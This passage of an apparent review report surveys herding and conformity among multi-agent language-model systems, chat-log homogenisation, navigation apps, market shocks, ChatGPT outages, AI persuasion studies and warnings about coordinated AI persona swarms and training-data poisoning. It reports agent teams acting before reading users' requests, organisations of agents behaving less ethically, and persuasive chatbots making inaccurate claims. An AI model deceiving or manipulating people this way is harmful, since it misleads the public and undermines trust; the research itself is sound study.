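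The last possible explanation is the growing count of recommendations. A trader saw a short list of trades, while a music agent might see a song with hundreds of recommendations. Hansen and Lee lengthened their sessions from eight rounds to twenty and still found no herding in the slow-price version, but twenty trades are a much weaker social signal than several hundred recommendations. Each trader also received a record of its own earlier decisions and explanations, which may have kept it consistent, whereas the music agents acted only once and had no earlier decisions to follow.

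The experiments therefore don't contradict each other. Models seem to stick to their own evidence when it is explicit and comes with a number, and to follow the crowd when their evidence is vague and the crowd is large and visible. The most important difference seems to be whether a model knows how good its evidence is, though the size of the crowd could matter as much. Most decisions outside a laboratory are closer to choosing songs, since even a professional investor rarely knows that a tip is right exactly 70% of the time.

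The trading result also applies more narrowly to markets than it might appear to, because each agent drew its own signal and so had independent evidence by design. Real trading agents that run on the same model and read the same news would share a signal, and following it would make them all trade the same way. Central banks have raised this concern, but Hansen and Lee's experiment does not test it.

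### Groups that depart from their members' preferences

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents meet in pairs and never see the whole group, unlike those in the music experiment, who saw a running total. Both members of a pair choose one of two words at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't, so agents gain by doing what others do, like drivers keeping to one side of the road. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters.

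The researchers compared the word a group settled on with the word its agents had preferred before meeting anyone. Groups sometimes developed a preference when their members had none, sometimes exaggerated one their members already had, and sometimes reversed it. For example, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

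The result was also more predictable in larger groups. Agents running on GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but they settled on "African" 60% of the time in groups of three, 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100, and practically always in groups of 1,000. A trial with a few agents would therefore have underestimated how consistently a large deployment would settle on "African".

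This danger differs from the one in the Music Lab, where separate worlds reached different outcomes and comparing them could expose a mistake. In this game, large groups of agents all make the same choice, so repeating the experiment would only confirm it. Which choice they make depends on the model. When the options were "her" and "his", models whose agents had almost identical initial preferences settled on opposite words.

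De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied agents that do see everyone else's opinion. They gave nine models 100 pairs of opposing positions, ranging from cats versus dogs to gun ownership versus gun control. In each simulation, typically with 50 agents, the program repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of the others' positions and asked it to choose a side. The agents had no memory, not even of their own last answer.

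One formula described almost all the models' choices. If *m* is the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to +1 when everyone holds the first, the probability that an agent chooses the first is

*P*(*m*) = ½ {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here β is the strength of conformity, *h* is the model's bias towards the first opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours and with any outside field.

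With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, for example, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time when the others are evenly divided, and a group that starts evenly split ends up almost unanimously in favour of it. When all the others hold the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 4% of the time. If more than about 72% of the group start with the second opinion, that share grows to about 94% and stays there, even though each agent would favour the first opinion if the others were evenly divided.

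Whether a group can get stuck like this depends on how conformity compares with bias. It is impossible if β is 1 or less. Above that, the bias must be smaller than

*h*꜀ = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) arctanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is 0.27 for β = 2. De Marzo and colleagues measured β and *h* for each model and pair of opinions. More than 60% of pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small version of Google's Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They checked the formula by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and it correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. With Gemma, groups always returned to supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels, because the model's bias was too strong for the majority to overcome.

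The same mathematics gives a tipping point, which is the number of "stubborn" agents, those with fixed opinions, needed to push a group from one state to the other. In the example above, about 20 stubborn agents could turn a group of 50 against the opinion its members favour. If the stubborn agents then leave, the group stays where it is, because each member now sees that most of the others hold the new opinion. De Marzo and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations and found that, for some opinions, stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group were enough. An agent responds to the opinions it sees, so a few very active accounts could have the same effect as a larger number of quiet ones.

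This only partly meets the report's definition of lock-in. The opinion dominates, but the agents never received new evidence that might have dislodged it. They had to answer without giving reasons, and the models ran with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The agents had little to go on except a list of other agents' views, and if the explanation above is right, that is when models herd most.

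### What tests of a single model miss

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning each agent, meaning training it to act in line with human values, does not guarantee a safe group. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because most of their "misaligned" groups held an opinion that the model disfavours on a question where people legitimately disagree, and none had abandoned a rule such as refusing to help with a crime. Flint and colleagues say that they use the word to mean a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values.

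In both experiments, the researchers could predict the group's behaviour from the behaviour of one model. Flint and colleagues recorded how a model responds to every possible memory of five encounters and ran their large simulations from those records. De Marzo and colleagues needed only the curve that relates an agent's choice to the balance of opinion around it. A test that also showed a model majorities of different sizes would therefore reveal much of the risk before anyone built a group, whereas questioning the model only in isolation would not.

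It is less clear whether better models will herd less. De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, while Hashemi and colleagues found the opposite. Reasoning may explain the difference. The models that herded least in the music experiment were mostly reasoning models. Among the three Gemma models, which were not reasoning models, the largest departed further from its independent preferences than the middle-sized one did. Increasing a model's size without adding reasoning may do little to reduce herding, or may even increase it.

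Making models ignore one another would not help either, because other agents are sometimes right. Hussain and Nielbo tested ways to reduce conformity in 23 models and found that methods that made a model resist wrong answers generally made it less willing to accept correct ones. Reasoning improved both abilities on questions a model could work out for itself, but the trade-off remained on other difficult and factual questions.

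### Acting alike without copying

Agents that run on the same model can also make each other worse off without any social influence. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), human and AI drivers received the same traffic warning. The agents tended to make the same prediction, that other drivers would switch to the emptier road, so too few of them took it. People's habits varied more, and their choices stayed closer to an even balance. In one mixed group, people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and agents' averaged 80, compared with 60 if the two had shared the travel time equally.

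*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of similarity between agents. Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs with a shared resource, and every agent's prompt contained a number. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. Across all groups, the two conditions used the same set of prompts, and the share of agents that chose each option was almost the same. However, with GPT-5.6 Sol, groups with a common number completed an average of 5.1 jobs, compared with 7.3 for groups with different numbers.

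The difference was in whether agents in the same group made the same choice at the same time. Their average behaviour was identical, so no test of individual agents could have detected the difference. Variety is not a complete remedy, since agents running on Claude Haiku made the same choice whatever number they had.

### Agents that work for different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests agents on the kinds of jobs people already give to software. Each agent works for a different user, and the users share something scarce: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging code before a deadline, or a group order. The researchers compared these teams with a single coordinating agent that works for all the users. In all four settings, the teams produced worse results for the group than the coordinating agent did.

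In the computing task, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that was too small for all their jobs. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the value of the best possible plan. Teams of agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. Many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share that ever took an action fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen with GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5.

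Other teams failed because agents acted before they had read their messages. When a group ordered food or booked a trip, one user had a particular request, such as only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had been sent this request in at least 94% of cases, but had read it before ordering in only 47–67%. At the clinic, teams often failed because agents were reluctant to act. Opus 5's agents tended to offer urgent patients a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, even when they had all the facts.

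These failures resemble the problem of the drivers and the shortcut, where serving each person separately produces a poor result for everyone. They are not herding in the strict sense, because the agents were not copying one another's choices. Some of the losses are also easier to repair than a cascade. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, compared with 46% when the researchers ran them again without that change. Clearer booking rules raised the clinic team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. But the fixes did not carry over from one setting to another. Putting one agent in charge helped greatly with the computing budget but made almost no difference to group orders. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that when agents from different households or companies meet, nobody may be able to appoint a leader.

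Teams of AI agents can behave worse than a single agent even when all their members work towards the same goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to simulated consultancies and software teams. The teams' solutions served the business goal better than those of a single agent running on the same model, but were less ethical.

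*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) likewise finds that training a single model to behave well does not guarantee that a team of agents running on that model will also behave well. One cause appears to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to leave a problem to someone else. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving the team a shared safety specification made the team behave as well as a single agent. The experiments used only Anthropic's Claude models, so other models may need different remedies.

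## Observations of systems in use: chat logs, navigation apps and financial markets

Records of systems in everyday use show what people do for their own reasons, rather than under conditions that researchers choose, and often cover far more people than a laboratory could recruit. But nobody assigned these people at random, so most patterns in the records have more than one plausible cause.

### A year of chat logs

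Qiu and colleagues, whose theorem gives the conditions under which a population and its AI lock in an early belief, looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat. This dataset contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over a year, through a site that gave access to them. If the models and people learn from each other, users' messages should become more alike over time, and faster whenever a version trained on newer human data arrives. Lock-in itself might take much longer to appear, but the team treats a loss of variety as an early sign because it came first in their simulations with language models.

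To measure variety, they had a language model extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and they grouped related concepts into a tree. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. Lineage diversity measures how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lie in the tree. Two concepts about fasting in Ramadan would probably share a small branch, while fasting and tax policy might share only the trunk. If the whole tree has *T* concepts and the smallest branch containing both has *B*, the score is

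*D* = 1 − log(average of *T*/*B*) / log *T*

The score is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. Because the formula averages *T*/*B* before taking the logarithm, a little exact repetition lowers the score a lot. In a tree of a million concepts, the score drops to 0.5 if one pair in a thousand is identical and all the others are unrelated. It also drops to 0.5 if every pair sits within a branch of 1,000 concepts, though that conversation would be far narrower. A falling score can therefore mean that people are raising a smaller range of subjects, or just that more of them are raising one popular subject.

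To link changes in diversity to new versions, Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden bend in a trend. Suppose diversity was falling by 1 point a month before the site switched to a new version and by 3 points a month afterwards. The researchers would attribute the extra 2 points a month to the switch. Other influences, such as a slow change in who uses the site, would not be expected to bend the trend on that date. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually, to check whether the bend came from a change in who was using the site.

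| | Main measure | Five other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 users | Fell | Generally fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5 users | Rose | Some rose, some fell |
| Bend at the January 2024 version of GPT-4 | Downward | Generally downward |
| Bend at the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 | Downward | Downward |
| Bend at the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 | Downward | One clearly downward, four unclear |
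| Individual users after new versions | Downward, not statistically significant | Downward, two of five significant |

The rise among GPT-3.5 users is a problem for the hypothesis, because OpenAI was updating that model too. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been learning to use a versatile tool for more purposes. They also consider whether users moved different kinds of work between the two models, but acknowledge that this would not explain the gap on moral and political subjects.

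The results for individual users are weaker than they look. All six measures point downward, but they are based on the same messages, so the probability of this happening by chance is higher than the 1 in 64 it would be if they were independent. Only two of the six results are statistically significant, and Qiu and colleagues regard both of those measures as secondary because they ignore how concepts relate to one another.

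Even a clear bend would not show what caused it. A new version might answer political questions more cautiously or write better code, and users might then change what they ask, even if the version had learned nothing from them. The logs also record what people discuss, not what they believe. Two people who take opposite sides on abortion, for example, raise the same concept. Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and want randomised trials. AI companies could run these on their own chatbots, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters the answers people see.

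### More uniform writing

The evidence that AI makes writing more uniform is stronger. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review studies from several fields. Some examine the models' own output. College application essays written by language models, for instance, resemble those of affluent applicants and vary less within each group than people's essays do. RLHF also tends to make chatbots' style less varied.

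Sourati and colleagues report that published writing is becoming less varied in style on Reddit, in scientific papers and in peer-reviewed journals. On Reddit, AI use is associated with a loss of the small language habits that once let researchers infer a writer's age or personality.

AI very likely contributed to this trend, because the models' output is measurably more uniform than human writing and many people now paste it into their own. The trend could also have other causes. The mix of people who post on a site changes, and Sourati and colleagues note that global communication technology was already reducing linguistic variety before chatbots existed.

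It is much less certain whether opinions are also converging. The review cites several studies in which language models favour mainstream views, often those of educated people in rich Western countries. When researchers ask a model to answer as a member of a group, it may reproduce the group's average view but not the disagreement within the group. These studies show which views users are exposed to, and exposure is only the first step towards changing what they believe. Two applicants can describe quite different lives in the same polished prose, and those who write poorly may benefit from the polish.

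### Navigation apps and total congestion

Harm from navigation apps would be easier to measure, because it would be lost time. Braess's paradox proves that sending each driver along the fastest route can slow everyone down, but it doesn't prove that this usually happens.

The share of drivers who follow an app can matter even without a shortcut that paradoxically slows traffic. Suppose 1,000 drivers all take a main road out of habit. The journey takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers on the road, so each driver takes 30 minutes. A side road would take 15 minutes plus one minute for every 20 drivers. If an app diverts 214 drivers to the side road, both journeys take about 25.7 minutes, and everyone gains, including people without the app. If it diverts 500, the side road takes 40 minutes, the main road takes 20 and the average is back at 30. If it diverts all 1,000, each driver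 takes 65 minutes.

Cornacchia, Böhm and colleagues found a similar pattern in *How Routing Strategies Impact Urban Emissions* (2022), which simulated city traffic using routes from real navigation services. Carbon dioxide emissions were highest when all or none of the vehicles followed the suggested routes, and lower when about half did and the rest took somewhat random routes. The suggested routes didn't account for the simulated traffic, so the services could not steer vehicles away from roads that their own advice had filled, as a real app can after some delay.

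Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016) reached a more favourable result in *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Routing Applications*. In their model of the Los Angeles road network, drivers with an app spread out until none could save time by switching routes, while drivers without one preferred the major roads. As more drivers used the app, the average delay and the total distance driven both fell. But drivers also cut through local streets to avoid jams, which increased traffic in towns beside the highways and imposed an externality on residents.

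In *Quantifying the Sustainability Impact of Google Maps*, Google's researchers (Arora, Cabannes and colleagues, 2021) estimated the app's benefit to its users by combining traffic data from Salt Lake City with a simulation of the routes drivers would otherwise have taken. They estimated that users saved an average of 6.5% of travel time and 1.7% of carbon dioxide emissions. The data came from the pandemic, when roads were quieter than usual, and the researchers expected larger savings in heavier traffic. But one driver's detour also harms other people most in heavier traffic, and an estimate of users' savings does not include that harm.

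All three results depend on simulation. Before-and-after comparisons of real cities would be hard to interpret, because app use grew at the same time as ride-hailing, delivery traffic and, later, working from home. On this evidence, navigation apps probably reduce average travel times where they spread drivers over roads with spare capacity. The clearest harm is to people who live on those roads. The argument that apps make a whole city worse off depends on them failing to account for their own effect on traffic.

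### Two market shocks before modern AI

Similar automated strategies have jointly caused losses in financial markets before. In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds lost heavily over three days. These funds use statistical rules to pick shares, usually with borrowed money. They buy shares they expect to do well and bet against the rest, so general market movements should largely cancel out. The US market rose on the first two of the three days.

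Hedge funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed events by applying a simple strategy to past share prices, buying the previous day's losers and selling its winners. The strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on the three days, then gained 5.92% on the fourth. Funds that had borrowed to enlarge their bets would have lost several times as much.

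Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then had to cut their own positions, which moved prices further. The mechanism resembles a bank run. The quick rebound fits this account, because bad news about the companies would have lowered their prices for longer. The account remains an inference because Khandani and Lo could not see who traded.

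The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is better documented. The main US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, set out the sequence of events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

1. An investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
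2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them rapidly to one another. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
3. This raised trading volume, which the program took as a sign that it could sell faster.
4. The fall spread from futures to shares. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss within minutes. The recovery in futures began after an automatic five-second trading halt.

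The third step is a crude feedback loop, because the program's sales helped to raise the number it used to decide how much to sell. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. This pattern looked harmless on an ordinary day but made the fall worse when a very large seller arrived. Deliberate manipulation may also have played a part. US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash with orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016.

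Neither episode involved AI in today's sense. The 2010 selling program followed a fixed rule and did not learn. Some of the 2007 funds may have used early forms of machine learning, but the damage came from similar holdings, borrowed money and forced sales. Language models could make similar holdings more common if many firms took advice from the same model. But they could also consider more information than a rule about trading volume, and some might recognise a fall in prices that had no cause in the news. The two episodes do not show which effect would be stronger.

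### When ChatGPT goes down

ChatGPT outages come closer to a test of shared advice than Hansen and Lee's trading experiment does, because they are unplanned and cut off all the users of one source at the same time.

Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes a study by Cheng Qiang, Lin Pengkai and Zhao Yue of eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The drop appeared only about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders. The drop was larger for companies that had published news that day, and larger among institutions than among individual investors.

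This is good evidence that investors relied on ChatGPT, but they could have done so and still reached different conclusions. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) used 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 to test whether ChatGPT made individual investors behave alike. Across 2,340 shares, she compared five-minute periods during each outage with the same times of day on the previous five trading days.

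| | Usual | During outages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of price movement common to the whole market | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Share of price movement common to an industry | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| Number of trades by individual investors | – | 6.3% lower |
| Volatility of share prices | – | 9.0% lower |
| Market-wide part of volatility | – | 27.5% lower |

The first two rows come from a statistical method that finds the single pattern that best explains shared movements across many prices. That pattern explained less during ChatGPT outages, so shares moved more independently. Xiaoxue He concludes that the chatbot is a "belief homogenizer" that turns scattered individual mistakes into a risk for the whole market. She calls this herding, but in Bikhchandani and Sharma's strict sense it would be spurious herding, because it works through a shared signal.

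She also found signs that some of the common movement was a mistake. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by individuals tended to precede further price falls over the next few minutes and then a recovery within days, which suggests overreaction. Heavy buying was not followed by a similar reversal. The effect was weaker for companies with more recent news, as expected if people depend most on a common source when they have little other information.

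There are reasons to be cautious about these results. If ChatGPT leads individual investors to the same decision, the gap between their purchases and sales should shrink during outages, but its size did not change significantly. The gap did become less steady, which Xiaoxue He takes as evidence of less coordination. Some of this would happen even if investors acted independently, because the gap varies more when there are fewer trades.

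A 6% drop in individuals' trades also seems too small to reduce market-wide volatility by more than a quarter, unless institutions changed their behaviour too. The sample has over 1.5 million observations but only 21 outages, so a few unusually calm afternoons could strongly affect any market-wide figure.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found that prices moved less during outages, but they attribute this to a loss of informed trading, which moves prices for good reasons. In their study, AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run. Both explanations could be partly right, since ChatGPT may help investors interpret company news but mislead many of them in the same way when there is little news. To separate the two, researchers would need to see what investors asked, what answers they got and what they then bought.

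*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of questions put to a chatbot and the answers it gave. Most of the variation in the answers depended on who was asking, so one service does not necessarily give everyone the same signal. Greater use was associated with more informed trading but also with lower liquidity, which makes it harder to trade without moving the price. Xiaoxue He also found that liquidity was worse when ChatGPT was available. In the chat records, the average tone of the answers about a share matched its price movement on the same day. The answers may have moved the price or repeated existing market sentiment, and Wu Fan, a co-author, favours the second explanation in an article from CUHK Business School. If he is right, chatbots follow market sentiment more than they shape it, though repeating that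 sentiment to investors could still strengthen it.

### What officials have counted and what they fear

Regulators have warned for several years that AI could make financial firms act alike. Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance* reports an early warning from the European Central Bank (ECB) that AI could distort supply and demand for financial assets if many institutions used it to decide what to buy and relied on the same few suppliers. Current evidence is more about whether those conditions hold than about whether they lead to the distortion.

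*Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports figures from *Where AI risks meet*, a speech that the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, gave in October 2026. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, but only 5% of asset managers in a survey said they gave AI full or partial authority over investment recommendations or trades. Those 5% could manage a large or a tiny share of the money, and the figure excludes managers who always accept a chatbot's suggestions without formally giving it authority.

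The ECB returned to the subject in November with a special feature, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the feature warns that firms can share a risk by using the same technology, even for different tasks. It draws on adoption surveys whose results are not directly comparable, because some use different definitions and cover different populations. It also calls for better data on how firms use AI.

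In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2026 that firms had yet to deploy advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that pose a systemic risk (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* reports that the committee nevertheless asked for more work on agents in payments and markets, and puts the top three cloud providers' share of financial firms' AI infrastructure at 73%. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a survey by a group that advises the Bank. It suggested that firms have few alternatives when they choose models and computing power, but it reached only the professional contacts of the people who ran it.

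A shared cloud provider and a shared model create different risks. Two banks that rent computers from the same company would both lose service at once if its cloud failed, but they can still run different models and trade in opposite directions. Only a shared model, or models with similar training, would give them a reason to make the same trade. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) treats reliance on a small cluster of providers mainly as an operational risk, and the 73% figure is better evidence of that risk than of herding.

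An operational shock of this kind has already happened. The Brussels Times reported that in June 2026 a US export-control directive led one provider to suspend access to two advanced models, abruptly cutting off European users. One model returned weeks later, but the other remained available only to organisations that the US government had vetted.

The herding risk has proved harder to measure. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together regulators from the world's largest economies, asked its members how they monitor AI. Its report, quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), lists "market correlations" among the vulnerabilities that are particularly hard to monitor, partly because data are limited and AI changes quickly. The FSB (2025) proposes indicators that authorities could follow, and describes how generative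 AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and pre-trained models. These are measures of the conditions for herding, and the FSB does not claim that AI has already made firms trade alike.

Regulators sometimes have more urgent worries about AI than herding. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to finance ministers about cyberattacks, high valuations of AI companies and investors' growing use of borrowed money. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) does not list similar trading among the letter's main concerns. But the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board has warned that firms with similar models could react to a shock in the same way and reinforce its effect on prices.

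Simulation gives that fear mixed support. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of AI in the same simulated setting. Algorithms that learned by trial and error coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run. Language models were less prone to runs, but they behaved differently from one another and were hard to predict. A market of language models might therefore be less uniform than officials fear, at least if the models do not share the same information.

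The suspension in June could provide better evidence than another survey of adoption. A regulator with records of which firms had used the two models could check whether those firms' trades became less alike when access ended, and more alike when one model became available again.

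## Deliberate steering of a population

Most of the harms described so far were accidents, but someone could try to cause such harm deliberately by controlling a source that many people consult, or by using AI to imitate a crowd of independent people. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite the episode to illustrate the common fear that a company could influence what millions of people believe by changing a chatbot's instructions.

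### A stampede in a space of beliefs

In *This One Simple Trick Disrupts Digital Communities*, Philip Feldman, Aaron Dant and Wayne Lutters treat opinions as positions in a space through which simulated agents move. The space has between 2 and 10 dimensions, each standing for a statement, and a typical run has 100 agents. Every agent has a position, a speed and a heading, which is the direction in which its opinions are changing. At each step it turns part of the way towards the average heading of the agents within its "social influence horizon", a radius *r*. An agent at distance *d* has the weight

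1 − *d*/*r*

With *r* = 2, an agent at distance 1 has a weight of 0.5 and an agent at distance 5 has a weight of 0. With *r* = 10, their weights are 0.9 and 0.5, so the distant agent has more than half the weight of the near one.

Changing the radius alone produced three kinds of behaviour. With a very small radius, the agents wandered independently, like nomads. With a medium one, they formed flocks that kept changing direction. With a large one, all the agents influenced one another, and the population bunched together and stampeded towards ever more extreme positions until it hit the edge of the space. The same behaviour required a radius about 2.2 times as large in ten dimensions as in two. Feldman and colleagues suggest that this may be why groups polarise only after they have simplified a subject.

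The researchers then gave one agent at a time far more weight and reach, to represent trolls or automated accounts amplifying somebody's posts. Populations that would otherwise have flocked began to stampede. They compare this to Native American hunters driving buffalo over cliffs. They prefer the comparison to "information warfare" because a war has two organised sides, while a herd does not know that anyone is driving it. The hunters used the animals' own tendency to follow one another, and a manipulator could likewise amplify opinions that people already hold without inventing any. However, the simulated manipulator aims to increase polarisation and does not choose where the herd goes, so the simulation is better evidence of how to start a stampede than of how to steer one.

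A few independent agents could disrupt a stampede. When 10% of the population were "nomads" who ignored everyone else, and the other 90% had the largest possible radius, the majority still bunched together but rarely reached the edge because the nomads drew it back towards the centre. Feldman and colleagues attribute this to the nomads being spread across the whole space. That explanation seems incomplete, because their printed rule averages headings, not positions. The centre is also only the average opinion, which may be wrong.

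The model leaves out most of what could stop a real stampede. Its agents have no evidence or interests and cannot stand still, so once they all copy each other's headings, they are almost certain to align. The researchers also did not estimate the radius for any real population. Feldman's follow-up, *Belief places and spaces* (2019), moves closer to real behaviour by mapping beliefs from text that people have written. It also reports that the paths of flocking agents accurately show the centre of their environment, while those of a stampede show little except that the group moved together. An AI that learned from a stampeding population would likewise learn little about the population's environment.

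### What one conversation can do

Experiments on AI persuasion replace the invented radius with measurements. People typically rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rate it again. A control group talks about something else. The largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*), covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Lin and colleagues, in a study published in *Nature*, tested chatbots that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe that experiment in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

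*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of champion debaters and professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions.

| Subject | Participants | Immediate effect of AI | Later effect |
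|---|---|---|---|
| Policy issues (2025) | 76,977 | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% left after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Trump or Harris | Over 2,300 | 2–3 points | About a third left after a month |
| Policy issues, compared with human experts | 6,923, including a donation experiment | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Signing a petition | 14,779 in two experiments | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signed | – |

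The effect on Americans' views of presidential candidates was probably small because most already had firm opinions. When Lin and colleagues asked about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits.

The AI's advantage over people seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it beat them by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell which claims were accurate. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive combination of model and method made inaccurate claims 30% of the time, compared with 16% on average. But instructing a model to make things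 up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion.

Tailoring arguments to individuals added less than one point. Someone who wanted to move a whole population in one direction could therefore give everybody much the same argument and lose little persuasive effect. They also wouldn't need the largest model, because extra training made a small, freely available one about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

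In the petition experiments, the methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The signature results are more relevant here because herding is about what people do. But signing a petition involves little effort or risk, so these results do not show that a chatbot could talk people into something risky.

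Disclosing that a chatbot is meant to persuade may make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people this reduced the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points, while telling them only that it was an AI did not reduce it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), however, a similar warning did not detectably weaken a chatbot's ability to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The results may conflict less than they appear to, because the second study's range of uncertainty includes a reduction in the chatbot's effect of up to about 6 points.

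### Imitating a crowd

A manipulator could also influence people by faking the opinions of others. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of coordinated AI personas that would keep lasting identities, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little supervision. Platforms often detect fake accounts because they behave too much alike, so these personas would be harder to find. One operator could use them to look like many unconnected people who happen to agree, which Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call a "synthetic consensus".

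In the 1992 cascade model, two fake adopters at the front of the queue would lead everyone behind them to adopt, as long as nobody suspected them. Real people are harder to fool for long. The effect of fake counts faded in van de Rijt's experiment, although false upvotes on the news forum had a lasting effect on ratings.

Those were single interventions, whereas AI personas could keep intervening. In the earlier example, 15% of people would choose an option if left alone, and everyone settles halfway between their own taste and the crowd's choices. If fake accounts backing that option permanently supply a tenth of the visible choices, real support settles at about 23%, and if they supply a third, at about 36%. Support drifts back to 15% once the accounts stop, whereas the groups of language models stayed where a stubborn minority had pushed them.

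Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional, and they report no experiment in which a swarm changed a population's opinions. Their main precedent is Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016. Researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could overcome the cost and slowness of human operators. They may be right, but producing posts more cheaply would not by itself increase the number of people who read them.

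Schroeder and colleagues point to pro-Kremlin websites that attract few visitors and seem to exist so that AI developers will collect their text as training data. If that works, people will encounter the sites' false consensus through chatbots they already use. The article gives evidence that such sites exist, but their effect on chatbots' answers is harder to establish.

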